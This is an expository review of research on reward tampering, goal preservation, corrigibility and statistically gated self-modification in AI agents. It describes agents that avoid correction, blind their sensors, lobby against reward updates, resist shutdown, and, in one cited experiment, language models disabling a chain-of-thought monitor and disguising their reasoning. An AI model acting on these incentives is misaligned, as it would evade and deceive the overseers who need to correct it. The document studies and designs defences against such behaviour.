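The delivery robot is still evenly unsure whether rescues cost the firm nothing or 20. It has just been rescued, and can stay in radio range or leave. If it stays, the dispatcher complains with probability 40% if rescues cost 20, and 10% if they cost nothing. A complaint raises the robot's belief in the higher cost to 80%, and silence lowers it to 40%. The overall chance of a complaint is 25%, so the average belief afterwards is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%, the same as before.

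When the robot's belief is p, the lawn is worth 9.5 − p and the road 9. If it stays, it will take the road after a complaint, for a value of 9, and the lawn after silence, for 9.1, so it expects 9.075 on each later trip. If it leaves, it learns nothing, its belief stays at 50%, and it expects 9. This robot therefore gains by staying to listen, whereas the robot that scored each trip by the reward in force gained by driving out of range.

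The robot could instead have a learning rule that treats every silence as the absence of a complaint, even though its world model includes the fact that no message can arrive out of range. With everything else unchanged, its belief is certain to fall to 40% if it leaves, and it expects 9.1. So it leaves, and the firm can expect only 9 a trip. The process is now riggable because the learning rule and the world model are inconsistent about silence. If both were wrong in the same way, the robot would see no advantage in leaving, but it would still draw the wrong conclusion whenever it was out of range.

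The main objection to assistance games is that their guarantee needs a correct model of how people behave, and nobody has one. More data alone doesn't solve this. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent never observes θ or the true reward, so it can't learn the likelihood from data within the model, and the designer has to supply it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested assuming that people choose better actions exponentially more often, but people whom the agent has misled or pressured may not behave that way. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make, even with a preference for simple explanations. Carey constructed cases that year in which the agent's inference goes badly wrong.

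Everitt and colleagues respond by letting people replace the learning rule while the agent runs. They design the agent to plan as if its present rule would stay in place, so it gains nothing by preventing a replacement. If the inference starts to go wrong, the user can substitute a rule that keeps the current reward function. This makes a wrong model less dangerous, but someone has to notice the error in time.

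A correct model still leaves the agent with one incentive, which is to make its evidence more informative. This usually means asking useful questions, but it could also mean interrogating the user by force. Unriggability limits which way the agent can push its conclusions, but not the methods it uses to reach them.

### Reward tampering as a path in a diagram

Blocking feedback is one form of reward tampering. An agent might also rewrite the code that calculates its reward, or deceive the sensors that the code reads. Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases with causal influence diagrams. In such a diagram, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are rewards and circles are everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond represents a causal influence, and an arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. For the delivery robot, three routes lead from an action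 to a reward:

- action → parcel's position → reward. The robot delivers the parcel.
- action → reward function → reward. The robot changes the function's code, or the feedback that trains it.
- action → sensor → reported position → reward. The robot makes its GPS receiver report that it is at the customer's door.

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows in the diagram leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. If every chain from that thing to a reward passes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

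Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input because the remedies differ. Designers can copy a reward function and run it on any imagined situation. They usually can't do the same with the relation between the world and the sensors, which they neither wrote nor control.

An agent can tamper with its reward function without direct access to the computer. In some versions of Super Mario, certain sequences of moves exploit a bug that lets the player run arbitrary code. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its score.

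### Optimising the current reward function

A standard agent scores each future step by the function that will be in force then. The remedy that Schmidhuber proposed for programs able to rewrite their own code is to use today's function for the whole plan:

- Standard agent: maximise Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)
- Current-function agent at time k: maximise Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

Here S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t is the version of the reward function installed at that time. Switching later to a function that gives higher rewards does not raise the current score, so the agent has no reason to switch just for the higher rewards.

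The agent may still have a reason to stop other people from changing its reward function, depending on how it predicts its own future behaviour. For example, the delivery robot's function is missing the rescue penalty, and a complaint would lead to the penalty being restored. If the robot predicts that it would then switch to the road, it has a reason to drive out of radio range to prevent the change. If it plans as though it would keep following today's function, it expects the same score whether or not the penalty is restored, so it has no reason to leave radio range.

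Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a grid world where the user wants diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area. The installed function wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can flip either weight by standing on a tile, and the function becomes correct if the agent visits the user. They derive the best behaviour for each design:

| What the agent maximises | Best behaviour |
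|---|---|
| The function in force at each step | Makes both weights positive and collects everything |
| Today's function, anticipating changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Today's function, ignoring changes | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| The user's true function, as in an assistance game | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
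| The function a safe default policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes gets the right answer here partly because it happens to meet the user. It has no reason to seek a correction either, so if the user weren't on its path, it could go on collecting rocks.

This agent has no incentive to influence its future reward function if two assumptions hold. First, the function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may gain by installing a function that makes it look cooperative. Second, the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on which function is installed. For the agent that anticipates changes, Everitt and colleagues add that the installed function must carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it to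 see how the user reacts.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function may act against what it knows the user will later want. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The agent can foresee that the user will want no more diamonds after the first million, but it starts the process anyway because its current reward function rewards diamonds. An agent in an assistance game could take the user's later change of mind into account and decide not to start the process.

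The same trade-off appears in ordinary learning algorithms. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards, while Sarsa uses the actions the agent actually goes on to take. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a test in which an agent on its way to gold worth 50 points can drink whisky for 5 points, but then moves at random 90% of the time. Q-learning values the state after the whisky as though the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so the agent has no reason to abstain. Sarsa learns that the agent rarely reaches the gold after drinking. But when people interrupt an agent by overriding its actions, it is an advantage that Q-learning ignores such disturbances, because the agent doesn't learn to avoid the interruptions.

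### Tampering with the input

Keeping the reward function fixed doesn't help if the agent can control its inputs. In another of Leike and colleagues' tests, an agent has to water tomatoes, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent gets a reward for every tomato that looks watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, all of them look watered, and the unchanged function gives the maximum reward while the plants dry out. Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents on their tests, and both generally learned to collect the visible reward well. But the agents did poorly by the designers' measure when the visible reward differed from what the designers wanted, as it does here.

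One remedy is a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations instead of the latest observation, so it can account for the agent having put on the bucket. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can be defined to reward the agent only while it follows that policy exactly. But a designer who could write this function could program the policy directly, so the result shows only that a solution exists.

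Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent under a bucket can still believe that the tomatoes are drying, and it needs that belief to predict what it will see when it takes the bucket off. It also gains nothing by planning to deceive itself if it evaluates plans with its present model of the world, because that model predicts that the tomatoes will be dry and the agent deluded, and the reward depends on the tomatoes.

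Beliefs inside a learned model are hard to read, however, and their format can change with training. One version might record 90% confidence in rain as (0.9, 0.1) and the next as (0.1, 0.9), which would reverse the reward although nothing in the world had changed. Such changes give an agent a reason to prevent further training of its model, but only if the agent anticipates them. The belief also has to contain the relevant facts. A model trained to predict observations will represent the tomatoes' condition only if some later observation can reveal it. And if the reward function wrongly scores certain beliefs as success, the agent can aim for situations that produce those beliefs, without tampering with anything.

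## When would an agent rewrite its objective, or accept a rewrite by others?

In the grid world with diamonds and rocks, the agent that anticipated changes to its reward function avoided the user who would have corrected it. Stephen Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any capable goal-directed system will protect its goals unless its designers counteract this tendency. Designers may welcome the tendency when it stops an agent from ruining its own objective, but it also makes a wrong objective harder for them to replace.

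### The argument for keeping a goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate the argument with a machine that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. It relies on four premises:

1. The machine compares its options, including changes to itself, by how many paperclips it expects from each.
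2. It correctly predicts that its future self will act on whatever goal it has then.
3. A future self that pursues paperclips will make more of them than one that pursues thumbtacks.
4. Changing the goal brings no side benefit that would lead to more paperclips.

A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would not change its goal to making thumbtacks, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Thumbtacks would satisfy the new goal, but that doesn't count in favour of the switch, because the machine compares the options before switching, using its current goal.

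### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, the agent has a utility function u, which gives each history a number between 0 and 1 and serves as a reward function. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and its next utility function, then follows the policy that is best for that function.

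Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value a plan. Suppose an agent at time t considers an action at some later step k, and h is the history after that action:

| Agent | Value of the action | Policy the agent expects to follow afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u_{k+1}(h) + γV^π(h)] | Its present policy, π |
| Ignorant | E[u_t(h) + γV^π(h)] | Its present policy, π |
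| Realistic | E[u_t(h) + γV^{π_{k+1}}(h)] | The policy π_{k+1} that the action installs |

These match three of the designs in the diamond grid world. The hedonistic agent uses whichever function is in force at each step. The realistic and ignorant agents both use the function they have now, but the realistic agent anticipates changes to it and the ignorant agent ignores them.

Suppose an agent will score 100 by its current utility function if it keeps its goal. If it rewrites the goal, it will score 0 by its current utility function but 1,000 by the new one.

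| Agent | Expects from keeping | Expects from rewriting | Choice | Result by the original utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Rewrites | 0 |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either | 100 or 0 |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keeps | 100 |

The ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, so it doesn't count the 1,000. It also assumes that it will behave as before after the rewrite, so it doesn't foresee the 0. It therefore expects 100 in both cases and may ruin its goal by accident.

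Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for the hedonistic agent to keep installing a utility function that always returns 1, which earns the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). This remains true even for a version of the agent that correctly predicts its future actions. They also prove that, for the ignorant agent, any two policies that differ only in one self-modification have the same value.

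The theorem about the realistic agent is the formal version of Omohundro's argument. If the agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later installs also chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility. This is because the agent considers every observation possible, so a successor that would act badly after even one of them is worth slightly less than one that wouldn't. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install the worse successor. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

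The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, so a successor may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise. The guarantee also assumes the agent knows what each modification does, and that its observations don't depend on which modifications it has made. It doesn't cover tampering with the input, as in the tomato example.

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He showed that an agent that judges outcomes by its own model of the world won't swap its utility function for one that makes self-deception attractive, provided that the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. A strictly better policy would have to do better after at least one observation, but the agent's own policy already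 picks the best combination of action and successor after every observation. Hibbard notes that the result isn't specific to model-based utility functions.

As Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard's proposition also holds for ignorant agents, because his third condition breaks every tie in favour of the current goal. This protection is weak in practice, because if rewriting the goal saved 1 unit of effort, the ignorant agent in the example would expect 101 units from rewriting it and would do so.

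### When changing the goal serves the goal

Omohundro listed three exceptions. An agent may have a preference about the form of its own utility function, it may need the memory that the function takes up, or others may treat it better if they can see that it has changed.

Miller and colleagues develop the last of these. They expect most cases to meet three conditions: the agent expects that changing its utility function will lead to better outcomes by the old function's standard, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

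In their example, an agent wants Alice to be nice and promises her a reward if she is. Suppose her being nice is worth 10 units of utility to the agent, and giving the reward loses it 3. Once she has been nice, the agent would be 3 units better off breaking its promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the agent gets 0. Now suppose the agent visibly changes its utility function to subtract 5 units if it breaks a promise. Breaking the promise would now lose it more than giving the reward, so Alice can believe the promise. She is nice, the agent gives the reward, and it ends up with 7 units by its old utility function.

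The theorems still hold, because their assumptions exclude this case. Alice has to read the agent's program, which Hibbard rules out, and her behaviour depends on the modification, which Everitt and colleagues rule out.

An agent that can rewrite itself may not be able to rely on a reputation for honesty instead of making such a change. It has less to lose by breaking its word, since it can win back trust with another visible change, and Miller and colleagues argue that others will therefore rely less on its reputation. Alice also has to be sure that the change is genuine and that the agent hasn't hidden a mechanism for reversing it. This exception doesn't cover the agents whose goals matter most, those much more powerful than everyone around them, because they don't need to win anyone's trust.

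Miller and colleagues don't count an agent that rewrites its goal just to get a higher score as an exception, because they think it was maximising the score all along and its designers were wrong about its goal. This is a fair description of the hedonistic agent.

### Premises that fail for bounded agents

A bounded agent may not foresee the consequences of adopting a new goal. Suppose an agent would earn 10 units a step for ten steps if it kept its present goal. A modification would raise this to 12 for two steps, but then the new goal would take over and the agent would earn nothing as measured by the old one. It would lose 76 of its 100 units. If the agent looks only two steps ahead, it compares 20 with 24 and accepts the modification.

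The premise that an agent will achieve more of its goal if its future self keeps that goal can also fail. The short-sighted planner in the corridor scored higher by the outer criterion when its reward included a small bonus for every step forward. It should accept the bonus by its own present goal. But it would have to look ten steps ahead to discover this by itself, and a planner that could do that wouldn't need the bonus. The short-sighted planner would have to take advice from an upper level with more foresight.

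Even an agent that is certain of its goal may have a reason to want people to be able to stop it, because they may catch errors in how it pursues that goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that human power to override an agent lowers the expected success of almost any goal that takes time to achieve, but it limits this argument to agents that see no corrective value in being overridden.

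Suppose a project is worth 100 units if it goes well and 0 if the agent makes a mistake. Overseers catch three quarters of mistakes in time to put them right, but they also wrongly cancel 5% of sound projects:

| Agent's chance of a mistake | Value without overseers | Value with overseers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 91 |
| 6.25% | 93.75 | 93.75 |
| 2% | 98 | 94.6 |

A clumsy agent benefits from deferring to overseers, but a skilful one is better off without them. Good behaviour from an early version of an agent is therefore weak evidence of how a more capable version will behave, even if its goal stays the same. This kind of deference also applies only to what the agent itself would consider mistakes, so it gives the agent no reason to let anyone replace a goal it considers correct.

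### Making an agent indifferent to correction

The realistic agent in the earlier example expects 100 units if it keeps its goal and 0 if it loses it. If its developers find the goal is wrong and prepare to replace it, the agent has a reason to sacrifice up to 100 units to stop them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a realistic agent may also switch off its own value learning or exploration if these lower its expected utility.

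In 2015 Soares and colleagues called the property that such an agent lacks "corrigibility". They wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not prevent or cause the button press, passes these properties on to any agents it builds, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

A simple reward for accepting correction is hard to get right. If the realistic agent receives 50 units for being corrected, it still resists, because it stands to lose 100. If it receives 150, it gains by provoking a correction that nobody would otherwise have made. Stuart Armstrong's method, called utility indifference, sets the payment to exactly the amount that makes the agent indifferent. When the agent's function changes from p to i, it receives a one-off compensating term,

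V_p − V_i,

where V_p is the total it would have expected under the old function and V_i the total it expects under the new one.

Suppose an agent scores each step by the function in force at the time, and expects 100 under its old function. If the new function would give it 1,000, the compensating term is −900, and the total is 100. If the new function would give it only 40, the term is +60, and the total is again 100. The agent can't gain by hurrying the change, delaying it or influencing what the new function will be. But this requires accurate estimates of the value under both functions. If the agent estimates the value under the new function at 990 when it is really 1,000, each such change earns it 10 units, and it has a reason to seek more of them.

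Soares and colleagues found that indifference also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. If the button contains a spare part worth 1 unit, the agent expects 101 units from dismantling it and 100 from leaving it alone. If protecting the button from an attacker would lose the agent 1 unit, the agent leaves it unprotected. It may also build assistants that have no button.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to ask people to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) challenges the usual requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage its shutdown. The paper requires only that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests, and only in circumstances that have to be specified.

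### A safety layer with a replaceable reward

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, built utility indifference into a design that lets people improve an agent's reward function repeatedly. The agent maximises a fixed "container" reward, which refers to a replaceable "payload" reward. Authorised people upload new payloads through an input terminal. If i is the current payload, p the payload one step earlier and s the current state, the container reward for a move from x to x′ is

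i(x, x′) + V_p(s) − V_i(s).

Here x is everything in the state except the two payload signals, and V_f(s) is the best total the agent could expect if payload f stayed in place forever. When the payload hasn't changed, i and p are the same, so the last two terms cancel.

Holtman proves two properties. The first is that the agent always takes the action that would be best if the current payload were never going to change. To see why, work backwards from the end of a run of fixed length, and suppose that from the next step onwards the agent's expected total is the V of whichever payload was in place one step earlier. At the next step that payload will be i. The agent's expected total for action a is therefore

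E[i(x, x′) + γV_i(s′)] + V_p(s) − V_i(s).

Only the first part depends on a, and it equals the value of a to an agent that will have payload i forever, so both agents choose the same action. The best action makes the first part equal to V_i(s), which cancels the last term and leaves V_p(s), as the argument assumed.

The second property is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. This requires that the payload signals inside the agent's computer affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. The terminal itself is part of the rest of the world, so the agent may still value it for spare parts.

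Holtman tested the design in simulations of a car factory. The first payload gives 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people come to prefer electric cars and upload a payload that gives −2 for each petrol car. At each step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby, which delays the upload by L steps.

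Without the compensating term, the agent loses 2 points for each step of lobbying and gains 10 for each step of delay, because it earns 20 points from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. It lobbied at every positive value of L that Holtman tried, delaying the upload for the whole 25-step run at L = 2, but it never lobbied when the term was included.

In a second simulation, people who see the factory still making petrol cars after the upload assume that it has a fault, and after three steps they disable its petrol machinery. This never happened to the agent with the safety layer, because it obeyed the upload. But for values of L between 0.4 and 0.8, it lobbied to delay the upload. The agent plans as though its payload will never change, so it expects to keep making petrol cars after the upload and lose its machinery as a result, and it lobbies to delay that loss. With more lobbying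 power, the agent did not lobby before the upload, apparently because it expected to be able to hold off the loss later.

### Bureaucratic blindness

Holtman calls this kind of planning "bureaucratic blindness". The agent's world model predicts the upload correctly, but the agent ignores the upload when choosing its actions. He compares the agent to a government agency that keeps awarding solar subsidies until the day the policy changes, although its staff know that the subsidies don't work.

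This kind of blindness can lead an agent to waste production time and neglect maintenance. In one simulation, the agent stopped production for a step to install extra petrol machinery, even when the upload came immediately afterwards and it never used the machinery. In another, the electric machinery would break at step 10 unless the agent serviced it at step 3. The agent skipped the service because it wasn't making electric cars at the time. After the upload, it built electric cars for three steps and then nothing for the rest of the run. An agent without the safety layer did carry out the service. Holtman fixed the problem by adding a penalty for neglected maintenance to the payload, but designers can do this only for needs they foresee.

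With the layer, the agent ignores changes to its payload, like the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues. This is a weakness if the agent might damage its own goal by accident, but it also stops the agent from resisting its developers.

### Letting the agent refuse, then rewarding it for accepting

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different route. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost, so it never needs to spend anything on preventing updates. Its reward for an action is then the long-run value it predicts for that action under the original goal if it refuses updates, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them:

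R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts, and without δ if it refuses.

The agent maximises only this immediate reward, but Q already includes the long-term consequences.

Suppose a robot can reach its target directly, passing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or can first take a detour to press a button that disables the tile. With δ = 0.1, the values might be:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
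|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by refusing, or by pressing the button if it cannot refuse. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts a shutdown.

Hudson proves that the transformation makes nearly any goal corrigible without lowering performance before the first update request. The proof assumes that the original goal places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has, and that the same action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The agent must also lose at least a little by disrupting the update channel. If it loses nothing, the transformed goal gives it no strict reason to avoid disrupting the channel.

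Another theorem covers an agent that misunderstands its training and values the reward itself. Such an agent still has no reason to tamper with its goal, because it receives the reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect. Hudson also shows that if the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, it can accept interruptions halfway through an action only if its reward doesn't depend on the action's results.

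Hudson's definition of corrigibility requires bureaucratic blindness. A goal is corrigible if a guarantee that it will survive future updates never changes which actions are best. If the car factory's agent declined to install petrol machinery because it expected the upload, it would fail this test, because it would install the machinery if its payload were guaranteed to survive. The definition excludes both preparing for a correction and resisting one, since both require the agent to take the correction into account.

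Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. With a prompt stating that their goal was to pass and that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt instead, this fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The transformed goal didn't reduce cheating, which occurred in 92.2% of cases, compared with 87.0% under the original goal. Because the intervention was only a prompt, the experiment doesn't show that training with the transformed reward would work equally well.

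### Can one reward function do it all?

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a limit on agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. In the class of environments it studies, the agent can take a shutdown action or an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a very high constant. No single reward function can satisfy all five of the paper's corrigibility criteria, which come from Soares and colleagues, across this class. The replacement action is attractive only to an agent that, like the hedonistic agent, counts whatever reward it will receive later. The theorem doesn't apply to Hudson's agents because they don't add up future rewards.

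*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises Nayebi's alternative, which ranks several utilities in strict order so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied. If obeying a shutdown command ranks above doing the task, no amount of task reward can outweigh it. Unlike an assistance game, this design doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

Thornley proposes that an agent should compare only histories of the same length. It would then have no preference between being shut down now and later, and so no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. Clark notes that his argument does not apply to such an agent, because its preferences are incomplete. Hudson objects that the restriction can reduce performance, and that the agent would treat even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

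### Slowing goal change down

Holtman's design depends on a container reward that stays the same for the agent's whole life. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that any part of a very capable system can stay fixed, because the system could work around it or persuade someone to change it. He suggests giving the system a "metagoal", a goal about how its other goals may change. In the simplest version, each change must be smaller than the one before by a constant factor c < 1:

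d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)).

G(t) is the set of goals at time t, N is the time between comparisons, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.5, all the changes add up to less than 2. With c = 0.99 they could add up to almost 100, so the rule alone doesn't keep the goals close to where they started.

Under this metagoal, where a system's goals end up can depend on where they began. Goertzel argues that the system will settle into a stable pattern, because the contraction mapping theorem guarantees a single resting point for any process that brings every pair of starting points closer together. The metagoal requires only that one system's successive changes get smaller. Suppose two systems each make every change half the size of the last, which satisfies the metagoal for any c above 0.5. One starts at 0 and moves by 1, 0.5,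 0.25 and so on, towards 2. The other starts at 10 and moves by the same amounts, towards 12, so they stay 10 apart.

Goertzel presents his mathematics as a sketch, not a rigorous proof, and claims only that the process should contract on average. He expects random events to keep the goals fluctuating slightly, and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the system may devote too little effort to the metagoal, rare shocks may undo its work, or the measure d may miss an important difference between goals. In more flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure can also change. Another family of metagoals, for "moderated goal evolution", would let goals keep changing indefinitely at a modest pace.

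A metagoal that makes each change smaller than the last also leaves less room for correction each time. If the first change has size 1 and the limit halves each time, the eighth change must be smaller than 0.01. If developers then discovered a serious mistake, they could no longer correct it in one step, and even unlimited further revisions would move the goals by less than 0.02 in total. The rule limits the size of revisions but does not require them to be improvements.

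## Can each self-revision be tested before it is adopted?

A gate lets a proposed change take effect only if the change passes a test. The strictest test requires a mathematical proof that the change is an improvement.

### Proof before change

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, can rewrite any part of its own program, including its utility function and the part that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms about its hardware, program, utility function and environment. The axioms can include probabilities. The machine searches through possible proofs while it works on its ordinary tasks. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that, by its present utility function, making the change now has a higher expected value than continuing the search. A new utility function has to pass the same test, so the machine normally keeps its goal.

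Suppose a rewrite would bring the machine 100 units of utility over the rest of its life, compared with 80 if it never changed again. If further searching would soon lead to a better rewrite, for an expected total of 115, the machine should wait, and true axioms won't yield a proof that it should switch now. Schmidhuber calls rewrites that pass this test globally optimal because each one beats both the present program and whatever the search was expected to find later. They are optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function, and the machine may never find a proof.

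Useful proofs are rare because they have to cover everything the machine will do after the change. An engineer who lowers a neural network's learning rate expects it to help because similar changes have helped before, but nobody can derive this from axioms. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the difficulty arises because complex learning systems rarely come with the model and the proof that the machine needs, not because the environment is uncertain. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements have no proof, so the machine may have to skip some helpful changes.

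An agent that hands over to a successor meets another obstacle if both act only on what they can prove in the same formal system. To conclude that its successor's actions will be good, the agent would like to prove that everything provable in the system is true, but no sound system containing arithmetic can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, such a system can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true" only if it can already prove P, so a system that proved this for every P would also prove every P, including the false ones.

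The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. In one series of systems, system 0 is arithmetic, and each later system adds the assumption that everything provable in the previous one is true. An agent using system 10 can approve a successor using system 9, but after ten such steps the series has no weaker system left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013 and described partial workarounds.

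### A lifetime budget for mistakes

Statistical gates rely on evidence instead of proof, so they sometimes let a bad change through. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a change that is no improvement. If an agent proposes twenty such changes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The remedy is to make 5% the budget for the agent's whole life. For example, the k-th test may have an error probability of

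α_k = 0.05/(k(k + 1)).

The kth test is allowed at most a 5%/(k(k + 1)) chance of a mistake, which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.012% for the twentieth. The chance of at least one mistake can't be greater than the sum of these chances, even if the tests aren't independent. That sum never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are, because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all but the first and last terms cancel.

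Sengupta (2026) points out in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that another natural schedule, 0.05/(2k log²(k + 1)), exceeds the 5% budget. Its terms add up to about 8.5%.

### Betting on an improvement

An agent that watches its own results may stop a test as soon as they look good. This invalidates an ordinary test planned for a fixed number of observations, because each extra look is another chance for a change to pass by luck. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the change is no improvement.

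We can think of it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the new version is better. On each fresh task the program runs both versions and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λX, where X is the new version's score minus the old version's, from −1 to 1, and λ is the fraction of wealth at stake. If the change is no improvement, X averages zero or less, so the gambler's average wealth can't grow. The wealth therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always stopped at 40 would have an average wealth above 0.025 × 40 = 1. In general, the gate can check after every task and accept the change as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α.

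With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Later tests then require longer winning streaks, but the required length grows slowly:

| Test | Allowed error | Wealth needed | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 20th | 0.012% | 8,400 | 23 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

The size of the bet also matters. A version that wins 60% of the tasks and loses the rest is a real improvement, but a gambler who stakes half their wealth on it each time will see that wealth shrink toward zero, because 0.6 × log 1.5 + 0.4 × log 0.5 is negative. One solution is to split the initial unit of wealth among several bet sizes. The total is still an e-value, and the portion staked in smaller bets can grow.

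### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues combine the budget with tests of this kind. Their program may first screen a change on development data. It then freezes the candidate, takes α_k from the budget, and compares the candidate with the current version on fresh data. If the evidence for the candidate is too weak, the program keeps the current version and does not return α_k to the budget.

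They prove that the chance of ever adopting a non-improving change is at most the total budget δ, provided that each test is valid given everything before it. If the utility function also stays fixed, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's true utility never falls. This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's, because a change only has to beat the current version, not whatever the search might find later. It also doesn't ensure any improvement, since a gate that rejects every change satisfies the theorem.

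In one experiment, an agent adjusted how finely it divided an interval when integrating 36 known functions. Its utility was the share of functions it integrated to within 0.001, so the researchers could calculate the true effect of every change. They ran each gate 2,000 times, for 40 rounds:

| Gate | Runs with a non-improving change | Final utility | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts after a quick screen of eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
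| Tests every change at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Spreads 5% over all tests | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Testing prevented harmful changes here, but the lifetime budget only increased the number of comparisons needed. At a tolerance of 0.0001, even the quick screen made no mistakes and reached the same utility as the budgeted gate with less than a third of the comparisons.

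In simulations with noisier effects, the budget reduced mistakes from 3.3–4% of runs to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect, and it also blocked useful changes, so final utility was lower in all four settings than when every change was tested at the 5% level. A change with an average gain of 0.1 had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level but only a 4.6% chance at the level used for the tenth test. No test limited to the same 512 comparisons could have raised the 4.6% chance above 14.6%.

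Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on an image classifier that was choosing its own learning rate. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in 25,000 test draws, and the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development data but lost 0.02 points in the test draws, and the gate rejected it. On a separate set of images, the rejected version was 0.04 points more accurate than the one the gate kept. These two tests show that the procedure runs, but they are too few to measure its error rate. The researchers describe their longer, earlier learning runs as exploratory because they can't confirm from the records that the accepted changes passed valid tests.

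### When a gate accepts too little

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared gates on agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the underlying language model stays fixed. Each agent had 30 rounds and 200 validation examples, and the researchers measured the true effects on 300 other examples. These are averages over two models and three benchmarks:

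| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: accepts any higher validation score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE: limits the error of each test separately | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
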